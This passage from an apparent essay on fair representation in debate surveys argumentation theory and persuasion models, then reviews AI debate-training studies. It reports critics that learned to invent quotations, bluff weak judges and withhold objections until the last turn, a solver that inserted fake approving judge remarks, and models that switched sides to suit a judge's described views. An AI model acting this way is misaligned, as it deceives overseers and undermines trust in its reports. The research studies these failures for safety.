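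Johnson derives three criteria from the ways Mill could have gone wrong here. Mill could have overstated or understated the objection, which would breach *accuracy* and produce a straw man. He could have answered it badly, breaching *adequacy*. Or he could have missed an objection he ought to have considered, breaching *appropriateness*. B's speech about the shops fails on appropriateness. Johnson admits that this criterion is the least developed of the three, and that in deciding which objections an arguer must answer "we are in uncharted territory".

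Govier objected that the duty has no end. If every argument needs a dialectical tier, and the replies in that tier are arguments, then each reply needs a tier of its own. A argues that the closure would clean the air. Someone objects that cleaner buses would do the same, and A replies that the city cannot replace its buses for ten years. That reply is an argument too, so A must deal with the objection that the city could lease buses, and so on.

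Johnson gives three replies. First, he meant only that the model case of an argument has a dialectical tier, not that every argument needs one. Second, whatever stops people from endlessly demanding reasons for premises should also stop them from endlessly demanding replies to replies. Third, a careful account of which objections matter would shorten the list of those an arguer must answer. The second reply is the best, since arguers do manage to stop giving reasons somewhere. The third depends on an account that Johnson had not yet produced.

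Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, proposes a more modest version of this duty. She distinguishes two kinds of case an arguer can make. An Exhaustive Case includes a good main argument and a cogent response to every objection and rival position raised so far. A Good Case responds only to the significant ones. In both, the arguer must represent objections accurately and may respond by changing their own position. Neither is final, since someone may later think of a new objection.

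Govier counts an objection as significant if, were it correct, it would refute the position or ruin the argument. She also counts it as significant if the audience takes it seriously, even when the arguer thinks it silly. She does not claim to have solved the problem of which objections an arguer must answer, and the communication scholar Michael Leff doubted that it has a general solution. He thought the answer depends on the situation. Johnson replied that people cannot pick out good arguments in a particular situation without some prior idea of what makes an argument good.

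Jonathan Adler raised a different difficulty, which Aikin (2018) sets out and tries to answer in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*. Adler thinks that answering objections is admirable but optional. People have limited time, so inquiry needs a division of labour, and an arguer with good reason to think an objection fails may dismiss it without explaining why.

Aikin replies by considering what the listener knows. New information can defeat a justification in two ways. Suppose A says that air pollution exceeds the legal limit. If B learns that the monitoring station is faulty, B has an *undercutting* defeater, which removes the reason for believing A but leaves open whether the air is clean. If B learns instead that accurate instruments show clean air, B has a *rebutting* defeater, which is a reason to think the claim false. Now suppose B wrongly believes that the station is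 faulty, and A knows that B is mistaken. A's argument is still good, and answering B may seem a waste of time. But B is not justified in accepting the conclusion until someone removes the doubt, and A's silence looks dogmatic to B. Aikin concludes that anyone who wants to persuade a listener rationally has to answer the listener's objections and any others the listener is likely to meet elsewhere.

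This is a good argument for Johnson's duty when the arguer is the listener's only source. It is weaker when an opponent is about to speak, because the opponent can raise the objection and the arguer can then reply. Some arguers also could not present both sides alone. Govier describes a study in which the psychologist Deanna Kuhn interviewed 160 people about subjects such as the causes of unemployment. Between 30% and 40% could not state a view different from their own, and half could not think of an objection to what they believed.

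### Leaving the other side to an opponent

A debate might be fair even if each debater argues only one side, as long as each supplies what the other leaves out. Economists have studied this possibility in models where informed parties try to influence a decision-maker. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information. The parties in its models provide information that the decision-maker can check.

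They found that a good enough judge may not need competition. Suppose a judge knows that the city has measured noise as well as air quality, and knows that A wants the closure. If A leaves out the noise measurements, the judge can infer that they do not help A, so A gains nothing by the omission. A judge who does not know about the noise measurements cannot draw that inference.

Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is generally not enough when the judge is less expert. The exception most relevant to debate is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Competition can then reduce or even remove the judge's need to know the subject and see through the parties' tactics. For example, if the noise figures hurt A, B will produce them. In other settings, the judge needs both competition and a sophisticated scepticism.

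In the simpler form given by the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, the central condition is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. A zero-sum debate between closing the centre and leaving it open meets this condition for facts that bear on that choice, since any such fact helps either A or B, but it can fail for facts about other options. Suppose that charging drivers a fee would clean the air as well as a closure and burden drivers less than a ban. This fact would hurt both debaters' proposals, so neither has a reason to mention it. The choice of the two answers therefore limits what the judge can learn, because opposed debaters bring out what separates those answers.

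This also works only if the information can be verified. A can produce the monitoring data but cannot prove today that a closure would prevent accidents next year. Two opposed forecasts may leave a judge no better informed.

### Rules for a judge with little time

Milgrom and Roberts's summary of their results doesn't mention that real judges have limited time. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) ask what rules a listener should set when the debaters know everything but the listener can hear only two points. Their model is small enough to work through by hand.

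A decision depends on five considerations, each favouring one side or the other. In the city centre example, these could be air, safety, shops, travel times and cost. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible states of the world. All five considerations count equally, so the right decision is the one that at least three of them support. A and B both know the state, and each wants to win whatever it is. They cannot lie, so A can cite safety only if safety favours the closure. The judge knows nothing about the state and announces in advance which arguments will win.

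If there is time for three points, the judge could ask A for three considerations in favour and never make a mistake. With time for only two, every format that Glazer and Rubinstein compare produces some mistakes, and they count the states in which each format leads to the wrong decision.

| What the judge allows | States decided wrongly, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| A wins by citing any two points in favour | 10 |
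| A and B each cite one point at the same time (best rule) | 5 |
| A wins by citing two points from the same group (air and safety, or shops, travel times and cost) | 4 |
| A cites one point, then B replies with one (best rule) | 3 |

The first rule fails in the ten states where exactly two considerations favour the closure. The third rule fails in only four of them. If at least three considerations favour the closure, two or more must be in the same group, so A never loses unfairly. If exactly two do, A wins unfairly only when both are in the same group.

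The last format is the best, but only with a rule that looks odd. One version goes like this:

| If A opens with | B wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| Air | Safety |
| Safety | Shops or cost |
| Shops | Travel times |
| Travel times | Safety or cost |
| Cost | Air or travel times |

Suppose that air, safety and shops favour the closure, which makes it the right decision. A opens with air. B can win only by citing safety, which B cannot truthfully do, so A wins. Now suppose that only air and safety favour the closure, so the judge should leave the centre open. A opens with air again, B again cannot cite safety, and A wins wrongly. A also wins wrongly when only shops and travel times favour the closure, and B wins wrongly when air, shops and cost do.

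The rule works as well as it does because the judge learns from what B leaves out. If B answers "air" with "shops", the judge concludes that safety must favour A, and so learns about three considerations from two remarks. This also explains why equally good points can differ in strength as replies. Under the rule, neither "air" nor "shops" answers the other, so when the debaters raise these two points, whoever speaks first wins.

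Glazer and Rubinstein think that ordinary listeners reason somewhat like this. They asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and the students could reply by citing improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, although geography is irrelevant to the question. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. The samples are small, and Glazer and Rubinstein call for more experiments, but the results suggest that a debater who doesn't give the obvious reply seems to concede the point.

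A rule that is easy to state may do worse than the table. If the judge requires B to answer a point with another point from the same group, the number of wrong decisions rises from three to seven.

Two changes to the model remove all the mistakes. In the first, A names three considerations that supposedly favour the closure, and B wins by showing that one of them does not. This resembles the single-flaw rule in Irving and colleagues' proposal, but here it does not reward a weak man, because A needs all three points for a majority.

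In the second, A may open by conceding a point. The five considerations form a circle in the order listed above. If A claims one, B must show that one of the next two favours B. If A concedes one, B must show that the one before it or one of the two after it favours B. If three or more considerations favour the closure, A has an opening that B cannot answer. Otherwise, B always has a reply. So even a judge who cares only about the verdict has a reason to let debaters concede a point without losing. But A concedes under this rule in order to win, so the concession is no sign that A has become fairer.

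These results depend on the strong assumptions that the debaters know every fact and cannot lie, that the considerations are independent and equally important, and that the judge sticks to an announced rule. Glazer and Rubinstein say that they are not offering a general theory of debate. They show that a judge who correctly interprets what the debaters leave out can reach the right answer much more often than one would expect from the amount of information presented.

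### Winning honestly and choosing what the judge learns

In these models, a debate's success depends on its verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that a judge can reach the right verdict and still be treated badly. Several true arguments may lead to that verdict, and a debater who chooses among them also chooses what else the judge comes to believe.

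Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so deserves to win. But that debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody has asked about. The debater can choose evidence that proves the danger and also suggests poor maintenance. The opponent has no reason to contest this, because the cause of the damage does not affect who wins. Opposing interests motivate debaters to bring out what matters to the verdict, but not to correct anything else.

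Holland and colleagues use a search problem to show that a correct answer can carry information about a question nobody asked. In a version adapted to the city, forty streets break the air limit and the judge asks A to name one. Any of the forty is a correct answer. Thirty are on one side of the river and ten on the other, but the judge does not know whether the north or the south has the thirty. If A picks a street at random and it lies in the north, the odds that the north is the dirtier side go from even to three to one. If A picks the street on purpose and the judge takes it for a random example, A decides which side the judge will think is probably dirtier.

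To measure the effect, they use a debate protocol that Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2024. One debater, A, claims that a long computation, parts of which may consist of human judgements, would probably return "yes". At each step of the computation, A reports how likely the next result is, and the other debater, B, accepts or challenges the report. After a challenge, the judge checks that step and decides who was right. Because the reports are based on samples, the protocol has to tolerate small errors. Many slightly different reports therefore count as accurate, and A can choose among them for its own reasons.

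The first result concerns winning. As long as A's departures from its honest estimates stay below a certain size, its chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself returns "yes". The second concerns what the judge's record reveals about the hidden question, which Holland and colleagues measure in bits. (One bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds.) If Δ is the size of the departure, T the number of rounds and h the initial uncertainty about the hidden question, the information revealed is at least proportional to

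h × min(1, Δ²T).

At a fixed Δ, doubling the number of rounds at least doubles the amount revealed by this measure, until the formula reaches its ceiling. A departure too small for anyone to challenge in one round can therefore add up to a great deal over a long debate.

In the range where A's chance of winning hardly changes, Δ has to be below 1/2,400 even for the least sensitive computations the theorem covers. Δ²T then reaches 1 only after more than five million rounds, although the theorem fixes this quantity only up to a constant factor. A round is a single step in a computation, so a long computation could have that many, but a debate of six speeches has far fewer. The proof also assumes that no step is almost certain to go one way and that the hidden question is open at the start. Holland and colleagues tested no AI systems. Their theorem is about small inaccuracies within a tolerance,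 not the selection of true evidence in their bridge example, and it does not show how strong an effect selection has in ordinary prose.

As a partial remedy, they propose letting B challenge a pattern of reports as well as a single one. If A's reports have leaned the same way over a recent stretch of rounds, B may ask the judge to check the whole stretch. In their model, an honest A defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, and an A who leans by more than a set amount wins less than 1% of the time. Checking a longer stretch catches smaller leanings but gives the judge more work. The check addresses only this strategy, and it needs an independent measure of what A should have reported. The bridge debate has no such measure for the choice of evidence.

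### When the weights are the dispute

The number of mistakes in Glazer and Rubinstein's model depends on the five considerations being equally important. In one of the three states that their best rule decides wrongly, air and safety favour the closure, while shops, travel times and cost count against it. With equal weights the centre should stay open, by three to two. If air matters three times as much as each of the others, the closure wins by four to three, and the rule's decision is correct. People who disagree about the city centre may agree on all five facts and disagree only about the weights. In their case, nobody can count the rule's mistakes until the weights are settled.

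Competition between debaters can bring out the facts without showing how much weight each one deserves. B can verify that a journey from the suburbs would take eight minutes longer, but the judge has to decide how much that matters, and each debater can influence the decision by choosing examples. A describes a child whose asthma gets worse on weekdays, and B describes a nurse who drives between patients and would see one fewer each day. Both stories may be true, but each makes one consideration more vivid. Milgrom and Roberts's result does not imply that the two influences will cancel out, or that the judge's final weighting will be right.

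The duty to answer significant objections also becomes harder to apply. Govier's first test is whether an objection would refute the position if it were correct. The complaint that suburban drivers would lose time refutes the argument for the closure only if their time matters enough, and A and B disagree about that. Her second test, whether the audience takes the objection seriously, avoids this problem because it depends on the judge's view. But if the judge has never thought about suburban drivers, a debater who leaves them out passes the test, even though the omission may decide the case.

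Opposed debaters, like the ten rules, can also leave out people who have no advocate, such as the couriers who deliver to the shops. On a factual question, this omission matters only if it changes the answer. But a question of value is partly about whose interests count, so whoever framed it as a choice between A's view and B's has already influenced the answer.

The fair-representation standard does not require B to argue for couriers or for A. But B may not leave out how much importance A gives to a reason, because that is part of A's view. Suppose A says that everyone has a right to air within the legal limit, and that no amount of convenience can outweigh that right. B tells the judge, "A wants the closure for cleaner air, but it would add eight minutes a day to drivers' journeys." A did give that reason, and the figure is true, but B has presented a right as a benefit to be weighed against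 eight minutes. This breaks the second condition, which requires B to keep the strength of what A said. B may reply that there is no such right, or that eight minutes a day for thousands of people should outweigh it, but B first has to tell the judge that A claimed the right.

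## Do AI debaters trained to win stay fair when told to?

A designer could put that duty into B's instructions, together with the rest of the fair-representation standard. B might not obey, because its reward depends on the judge's verdict. The closest published test of a conflict between instructions and reward is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on rewards that another model assigns. The Google DeepMind researchers told a model to criticise maths solutions honestly, then rewarded it for getting those solutions rejected.

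### A critic with instructions to be honest

One model plays both debaters. As the solver, it answers a problem like those in American school competitions and shows its working. As the critic, it reads that solution and critiques it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In both roles it can reason privately before writing. A weaker model then judges whether the solver's final answer is correct. This judge is "frozen", meaning it does not learn during training, whereas the debaters do.

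The judge votes eight times on each debate. The solver's reward is the share of votes it wins, and the critic's reward is the remaining share, so if the solver wins six votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Kenton and colleagues know the right answers, but in these runs they use them only to measure progress, because they want to imitate tasks without an answer key.

They wrote two sets of instructions for the critic.

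| | Honest Broker | Incentive-Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's job | Serve the truth first, then help the judge reach the right conclusion | Give the strongest possible evidence against the solution |
| If the solution is wrong | Explain the one error that changes the answer, and leave out minor faults | The same |
| If the critic finds no error | Confirm that the solution has no material flaws | Never suggest that the solution is correct, and point the judge to the part that most needs checking |

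The Honest Broker prompt also tells the critic that it fails in its role if it misleads the judge or causes the solver to lose unfairly.

The prompts differ mainly over correct solutions, and there the reward favours the Incentive-Aligned one. If the critic confirms a correct solution, the judge will probably give the solver all eight votes, and the critic will get nothing. If the critic instead raises a weak objection that changes one vote, it gets 0.125. A failed objection doesn't reduce its reward as long as it keeps to the word limit.

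### What the critic learned

Early in training, the critic often admitted that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, and Kenton and colleagues report the same behaviour under both prompts. The critic mainly used two tactics. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped or claims it had not justified, which the judge found convincing, and it quibbled about the wording of the problem, for instance over whether its numbers had to be real. Quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes, but they occasionally won some, so the critic did better by quibbling than by conceding.

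The comparison uses only four training runs, three with the Honest Broker prompt at different word limits and one with the Incentive-Aligned prompt. Still, the result is what one would expect from the reward.

Neither tactic necessarily breaks the fair-representation standard. A critic may fairly point out a step that the solver skipped, and on Lewiński's account it may press an ambiguity that the context leaves open. But the critic also stopped admitting that it had found nothing wrong. The Honest Broker prompt requires this admission, but the fair-representation standard covers only what a speaker says about the opponent's view. A debater could therefore meet the standard and still mislead the judge about whether there was anything to object to.

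One of the transcripts that Kenton and colleagues print does contain a breach. The problem asks when three expressions form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number, so the square of the middle term equals the product of the outer two. The solver says it will use this equation when the first term is not zero and consider zero separately, but then uses the same equation to rule out zero. The critic describes this accurately, calls it an error that changes the outcome, and tells the judge that the solver is wrong. But a geometric sequence that starts with zero contains only zeros, so the solver is right to rule that case out, and its answer is correct. The critic treats a loose piece of reasoning as a refutation of the solution, which is a weak man and forbidden by the fifth condition. The judge works through the algebra and rules for the solver.

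The critic behaved much worse in front of a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems by itself. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing. It routinely invented direct quotations from the solver or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and it used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed. Honest Broker was the default prompt, so the critic had probably been told not to mislead the judge.

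An invented quotation breaks the standard's first condition, that every attributed claim must trace to something the opponent said. It is the easiest breach to prove, since anyone can search the solver's text for the quoted words. But Kenton and colleagues do not report how often debaters invented quotations. They based their account of the debaters' behaviour on a partly automated reading of the transcripts, so "routinely" is an impression.

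The judge also had no reason to penalize such a breach. It was instructed to ignore persuasive language, treat the critique with suspicion, and rule only on whether the solver's final answer was correct. A judge that followed these instructions and noticed an invented quotation would still have to rule for the critic if the answer was wrong.

### Room for a fair restatement

The word limits address a problem found in preliminary experiments. Without them, critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour the longer text. Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless designers restrict the players. With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and could sometimes dominate, though the solver's accuracy held up.

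They acknowledge that short critiques leave too little room to explain a subtle error. A fair restatement needs room too. In the city centre example, the version of B's speech that met the standard ran to 84 words, about sixty of them on A's view. A 50-word limit would have ruled it out. A 100-word limit would have left B about forty words for objections, but a debater rewarded for winning would rather use all 100 for objections.

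A rebuttal gives the solver a chance to correct the record. In one debate before the weakened judge, the solver had found two unknown numbers by direct calculation and had added a discussion of a related function. The critic named no error, but urged the judge to concentrate on that discussion and described it as crucial to the solver's argument. The calculation does not depend on it, so the critic had exaggerated its importance. The solver replied, "Bob misrepresents my argument," with some justice, and the judge ruled for the solver. ("Alice" and "Bob" are the solver's and the critic's names in the prompts.)

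With the weakened judge, debates with a rebuttal kept the judge's verdicts more accurate and produced better solutions than debates without one, which did better than having no critic. The rebuttal did not help the standard judge in preliminary tests. The rebuttals were not fair, since the solver learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic.

### Better answers from unfair critics

The solver still did better with an unfair critic than with no critic. Kenton and colleagues compare debate with a baseline that has the same judge but no critic. They also compare it with training on verified answers, which shows roughly how much the solver could improve. The table gives the solver's highest accuracy on problems not used in training.

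| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solver alone before the judge | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closes about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on verified answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a probability above 99% that debate beats the baseline, but they warn that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

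They give more weight to what happened after the peak. The baseline solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because the solver was learning to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop training the baseline solver, so a method that does not get worse has a practical advantage.

To measure how far the judge had been fooled, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the true answers. If TP and TN count the right and wrong solutions that the judge classified correctly, FP the wrong solutions it accepted and FN the right ones it rejected, the coefficient is

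(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The coefficient equals 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a judge who approved everything would score higher as the solver improved. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer in debate.

The baseline solver also began to insert remarks into its solutions as though the judge or the critic had made them. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. One printed solution with a wrong final answer contains the line "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." No critic took part in that exchange, and the judge accepted the answer. The solver without an opponent therefore went further in inventing an opponent's words than the trained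 critic did, and having a real opponent stopped this behavior.

Training also overrode instructions to be dishonest, but only for the solver. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to hide a subtle mistake in its working and give a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving a problem correctly was the easier way to win. When they also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic, which won by bluffing, kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver's accuracy did not.

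Kenton and colleagues do not know in detail why debate worked. A plausible reason is that even an unfair critic weakens the case for wrong solutions more than for right ones, if the judge does some checking. In the geometric sequence problem, the judge could test the critic's objection by doing the algebra, so the critic's misleading account of the solver's reasoning did little harm.

That protection is weaker for questions of value. A judge cannot calculate whether the city should close its centre, so the verdict depends much more on the judge's understanding of A's case, which an invented quotation would distort. In a post with the same title as the paper, Google DeepMind calls debate a potentially hopeful direction for "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answers. According to the paper, a judge may find it substantially harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in such subjects,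 and none of its experiments covers them.

### Other trained critics

Research on debate training has mostly measured judges or answers, not the debaters' conduct. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first evidence that training debaters against copies of themselves makes a judge more accurate. An earlier attempt had found no significant gain. Their debaters argued about multiple-choice questions on long texts and had to defend a wrong answer half the time. The researchers expected debates between better debaters to help the judge as long as the debaters get better at refuting as well as arguing. A critic that learns to bluff doesn't meet this condition, because it gets better at winning without getting better at refuting.

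*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment much like Google DeepMind's, in which the critic learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language. In one run, the weaker of the two judges began to reject far more correct solutions within about fifty training steps. The stronger judge also did this, but more slowly and less severely.

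When Wells and colleagues gave the critic two turns, it learned a strategy that they call a "back-stab". It first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then declared it incorrect in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Unlike a debater under Irving and colleagues' rules, this critic could reverse its verdict and win. It could do so without misquoting the solver, and the fair-representation standard has no condition against withholding an objection until the other side can't answer.

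Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic always gains if the judge rejects the solution, has no incentive to be honest, and speaks last. They expect the same problem with other models and subjects. Kenton and colleagues object that the problems were too easy for the model Wells and colleagues used, whose reasoning had to be restricted to leave any room for improvement. Their own experiments used harder problems, and the judge held up much better. But they also needed word limits to get that result, so the two groups agree that an unrestricted critic will probably learn to exploit the judge.

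The solver in the study by Wells and colleagues kept improving even as the judge rejected more of its correct answers. With the weaker judge, it also did better than a solver with no critic. However, the published curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers had spent more effort on the prompts for debate. They point out that a developer who plans to use only the solver's answers might accept an unfair critic. This is reasonable for mathematics, but not for a question like the one about the city centre, where the user needs both sides. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the solver and the critic are the same model, but the experiment did not test whether the critic's habits carry over into ordinary answers.

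A critic that never trains to win would have no such habits. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) provides some evidence that such a critic might be enough. To save compute, the group generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then simulated training by giving more weight to those that did best with the judge. The problems came from programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but choosing the critiques that were best at winning added almost no further accuracy.

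If that held in real training, designers could leave the critic untrained and rely on its instructions. But in preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, debates with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. The two results may be compatible, because selecting from a fixed set of solutions cannot reveal a trick that a solver would discover only after long training against a critic that never adapts. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 problems in its main experiment, and it describes its evidence on training the critic as inconclusive.

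Arcadia Alignment's debaters had no private reasoning, so the judge sometimes saw the critic list several flaws, withdraw each of them, and only then find a real one. Arcadia Alignment reports that the judge had become suspicious of the critic by then. Judges can therefore penalise false accusations, but only if they recognise them as false, and here the critic had admitted that they were.

Kenton and colleagues also tried letting debates end in a draw, which could have given honest critics a better result than defeat when they confirmed a correct solution. But those trials, also preliminary, did no better than the baseline.

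### Choosing sides on questions of value

Mathematics problems have correct answers, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied questions that don't, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They did not train any debaters. They asked four models 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, several times each and in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. They treated those answers as the models' prior views, though they acknowledged that this is a relatively weak way of measuring belief.

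Each model then chose which side to defend before a judge. Carro and colleagues gave it a description of the judge designed to conflict with its prior view. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution was told its judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that would suit the judge. Without the description, they rarely departed from their prior view.

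This weakens the safeguard that Irving and colleagues saw in letting debaters choose their own answers. On questions of value, there may be no true answer to give one side an advantage, and a debater who knows the judge's opinions can choose the side the judge already favours. If both debaters can choose, a judge known to dislike cars might never hear the case for leaving the centre open to them.

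In the debates, each model had three turns of about 200 words. Both debaters were told to treat winning as the main objective and never to concede, so the experiment does not test whether they stay fair when instructed to. The actual judge, a weaker model, had no assigned character and was told to be objective. All four models won more often when defending their prior view than when arguing against it.

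Carro and colleagues regard this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge already shared the debaters' prior view, in which case a debater defending that view would tend to win even with poor arguments. Most models would give the same answer to many of the dilemmas, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. The judge chose the same side in about 85% of its verdicts on a given question, no matter which models were debating, and Carro and colleagues infer that its own beliefs played a substantial part.

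Carro and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare pairs of arguments that a single model had written for and against its prior view. It generally preferred the arguments against, especially for clarity and relevance. Those arguments cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest that, as with human liars, defending something one doesn't believe may lead to more elaborate speech, though they doubt that models resemble people very closely in this. The debater may also have needed more evidence to defend the less popular side. Either way, a judge who goes by the quality of the writing may favor the side that the model would not have chosen.

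When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker gets the last word and an extra chance to attack. Carro and colleagues did not check whether the debaters described each other accurately, so their results do not show whether the more aggressive arguments were also less fair.

### Has anyone rewarded fairness itself?

No published experiment seems to have rewarded a debater for describing its opponent accurately. Wells and colleagues suggest a similar incentive, a large penalty for the critic whenever the solver can show that a criticism is spurious. They did not yet know whether such fixes make the game sound or only expose subtler faults.

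The closest practical example is a side experiment by Kenton and colleagues, who kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. In one version, they rewarded the critic for correctly judging whether solutions were right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. The critic can therefore learn to recognise when it should concede.

In the other version, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones. The critic improved, but slowly. The researchers think the judge's votes may have been too erratic to learn from, or the judge may have been too hard to persuade. They did not examine the transcripts in detail, so it is unclear whether a critic rewarded for correct verdicts also stopped misquoting the solver.

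The reward depended on the judge's verdict, so a critic could earn it without being fair, for example by inventing a quotation that led the judge to reject a solution that really was wrong. Training of this kind also needs an answer key, which the city centre debate lacks.

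## Do judges notice when an opponent is misrepresented?

Google DeepMind's critic began inventing quotations when its judge was weak enough to be fooled by them. In general, distorting an opponent's view helps a debater only if the judge misses the distortion, or notices it and rules for the debater anyway. Psychologists and linguists have studied both possibilities in human readers, mostly using short exchanges between two people that involved no AI.

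### Who falls for a straw man

*(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) describes one of the first experiments on whether straw men persuade, published by Bizer, Kozak and Holterman in 2009. Participants read statements by two fictitious candidates for public office and said which candidate they preferred. One statement either contained a straw man or did not. The researchers also varied how much the election mattered to participants by placing it in their own state or a distant one.

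Across all participants, the straw man made no difference. It won support for the candidate who used it when the election was far away, but had no effect when the election was in the reader's own state. It also worked better on people who like to settle on an opinion quickly. Bizer and colleagues concluded that a straw man appeals more to people who are not inclined to read a message carefully. Younis reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so that report doesn't show how many votes a straw man might win.

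Someone paid to judge many AI debates about cities they will never visit is more like the reader in the distant state than like the local voter. The weakened judge that Kenton and colleagues used was in a similar position.

### Less trusted but no less persuasive

Younis then ran three experiments with 200 people each. Participants read six short exchanges about which of two charities should receive a donation. Speaker A gave two reasons for one charity, and speaker B answered with a reason for the other. Before giving that reason, B restated A's view accurately, restated it inaccurately or did not restate it. The rest of the exchange stayed the same.

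In a separate test, 81 readers rated how accurately B had represented A, on a scale from 1 to 7. The accurate restatements averaged 4.88 and the distorted ones 2.54. So people can tell a distortion from a fair restatement when A's words are in front of them and a researcher asks them to compare the two. In the main experiments, each group rated something other than accuracy, also on seven-point scales.

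| What participants rated | Distorted, compared with accurate | Distorted, compared with no restatement |
|---|---|---|
| How trustworthy B was | 0.39 lower | 0.35 lower |
| How reasonable B's reply was | 0.74 lower | 0.67 lower |
| How far they agreed with B and found B persuasive | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Which charity they would choose | No significant difference | No significant difference |

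The second experiment used the same scale as van Eemeren and colleagues to test the standpoint rule, which their own studies had left out. Ordinary readers regard a straw man as unreasonable and trust the speaker less, but they do not switch to the other side. Younis suggests that readers judged B's conduct separately from B's case. B gave the same reason for the second charity in every version, and the distortion did not make that reason better or worse.

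This is sensible of the readers, but it is awkward for anyone who hopes judges will enforce fairness. An AI debater's reward depends on the verdict, which is much closer to the choice of charity than to the rating of trust. If these readers had been the judges, a debater would have neither gained nor lost by distorting its opponent's view. A loss of trust might still matter in a longer debate, once B asks the judge to take its word for something. Younis raises that possibility but did not test it, and A never had a chance to reply in these exchanges.

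Restating A's view accurately didn't help B either, compared with ignoring it. This may be because B restated A's arguments without answering them. Younis points to earlier research on persuasive messages, in which speakers who mentioned and refuted the other side's arguments seemed more credible and persuasive than speakers who gave only their own side. Mentioning those arguments without refuting them did not help. If the same is true of debates, B would do better to describe A's argument about air pollution correctly and then say what is wrong with it, which the fair-representation standard also calls for.

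### How wording hides a distortion

Some straw men are easier to accept than others. Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) compared different wordings in three experiments in French.

They found that a straw man is more acceptable when it attacks the opponent's argument than when it attacks the standpoint. In the city centre dispute, exaggerating A's reason ("A says that nobody can breathe there") should be more acceptable than exaggerating A's proposal ("A wants to ban all cars"). A straw man is also more acceptable when its two parts stand side by side than when a word like *puisque* ("since") joins them. Readers should therefore accept "The air is poisonous. A wants every car gone" more readily than "A wants every car gone, since the air is poisonous." In later work, which Younis summarises, the same researchers suggested that the connecting word alerts readers that B may be attributing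 to A something A did not say.

The third experiment showed that a straw man is more acceptable when it echoes what the opponent said explicitly than when it echoes what the opponent only implied. In an AI debate, though, the explicit kind is also easier to catch, because the judge can compare B's version with A's sentence in the transcript. A distortion of something A implied may sound less convincing, but the judge can't settle whether it is wrong by pointing to a sentence in the transcript.

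Wording changed how acceptable the straw men were, but it did not make them as acceptable as fair replies. Schumann (2022), in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?*, notes that participants in the group's experiments always agreed less with a speaker who used one. Younis found otherwise, perhaps because Younis's speaker went on to give an independent argument that readers could agree with. In two further experiments, Schumann showed that people easily recognise that someone who uses a straw man disagrees with the person they misrepresent. This is of little use to the judge of an AI debate, who already knows that the debaters disagree and has to recognise that B is disagreeing with something A did not say.

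### Detective stories with one manipulative side

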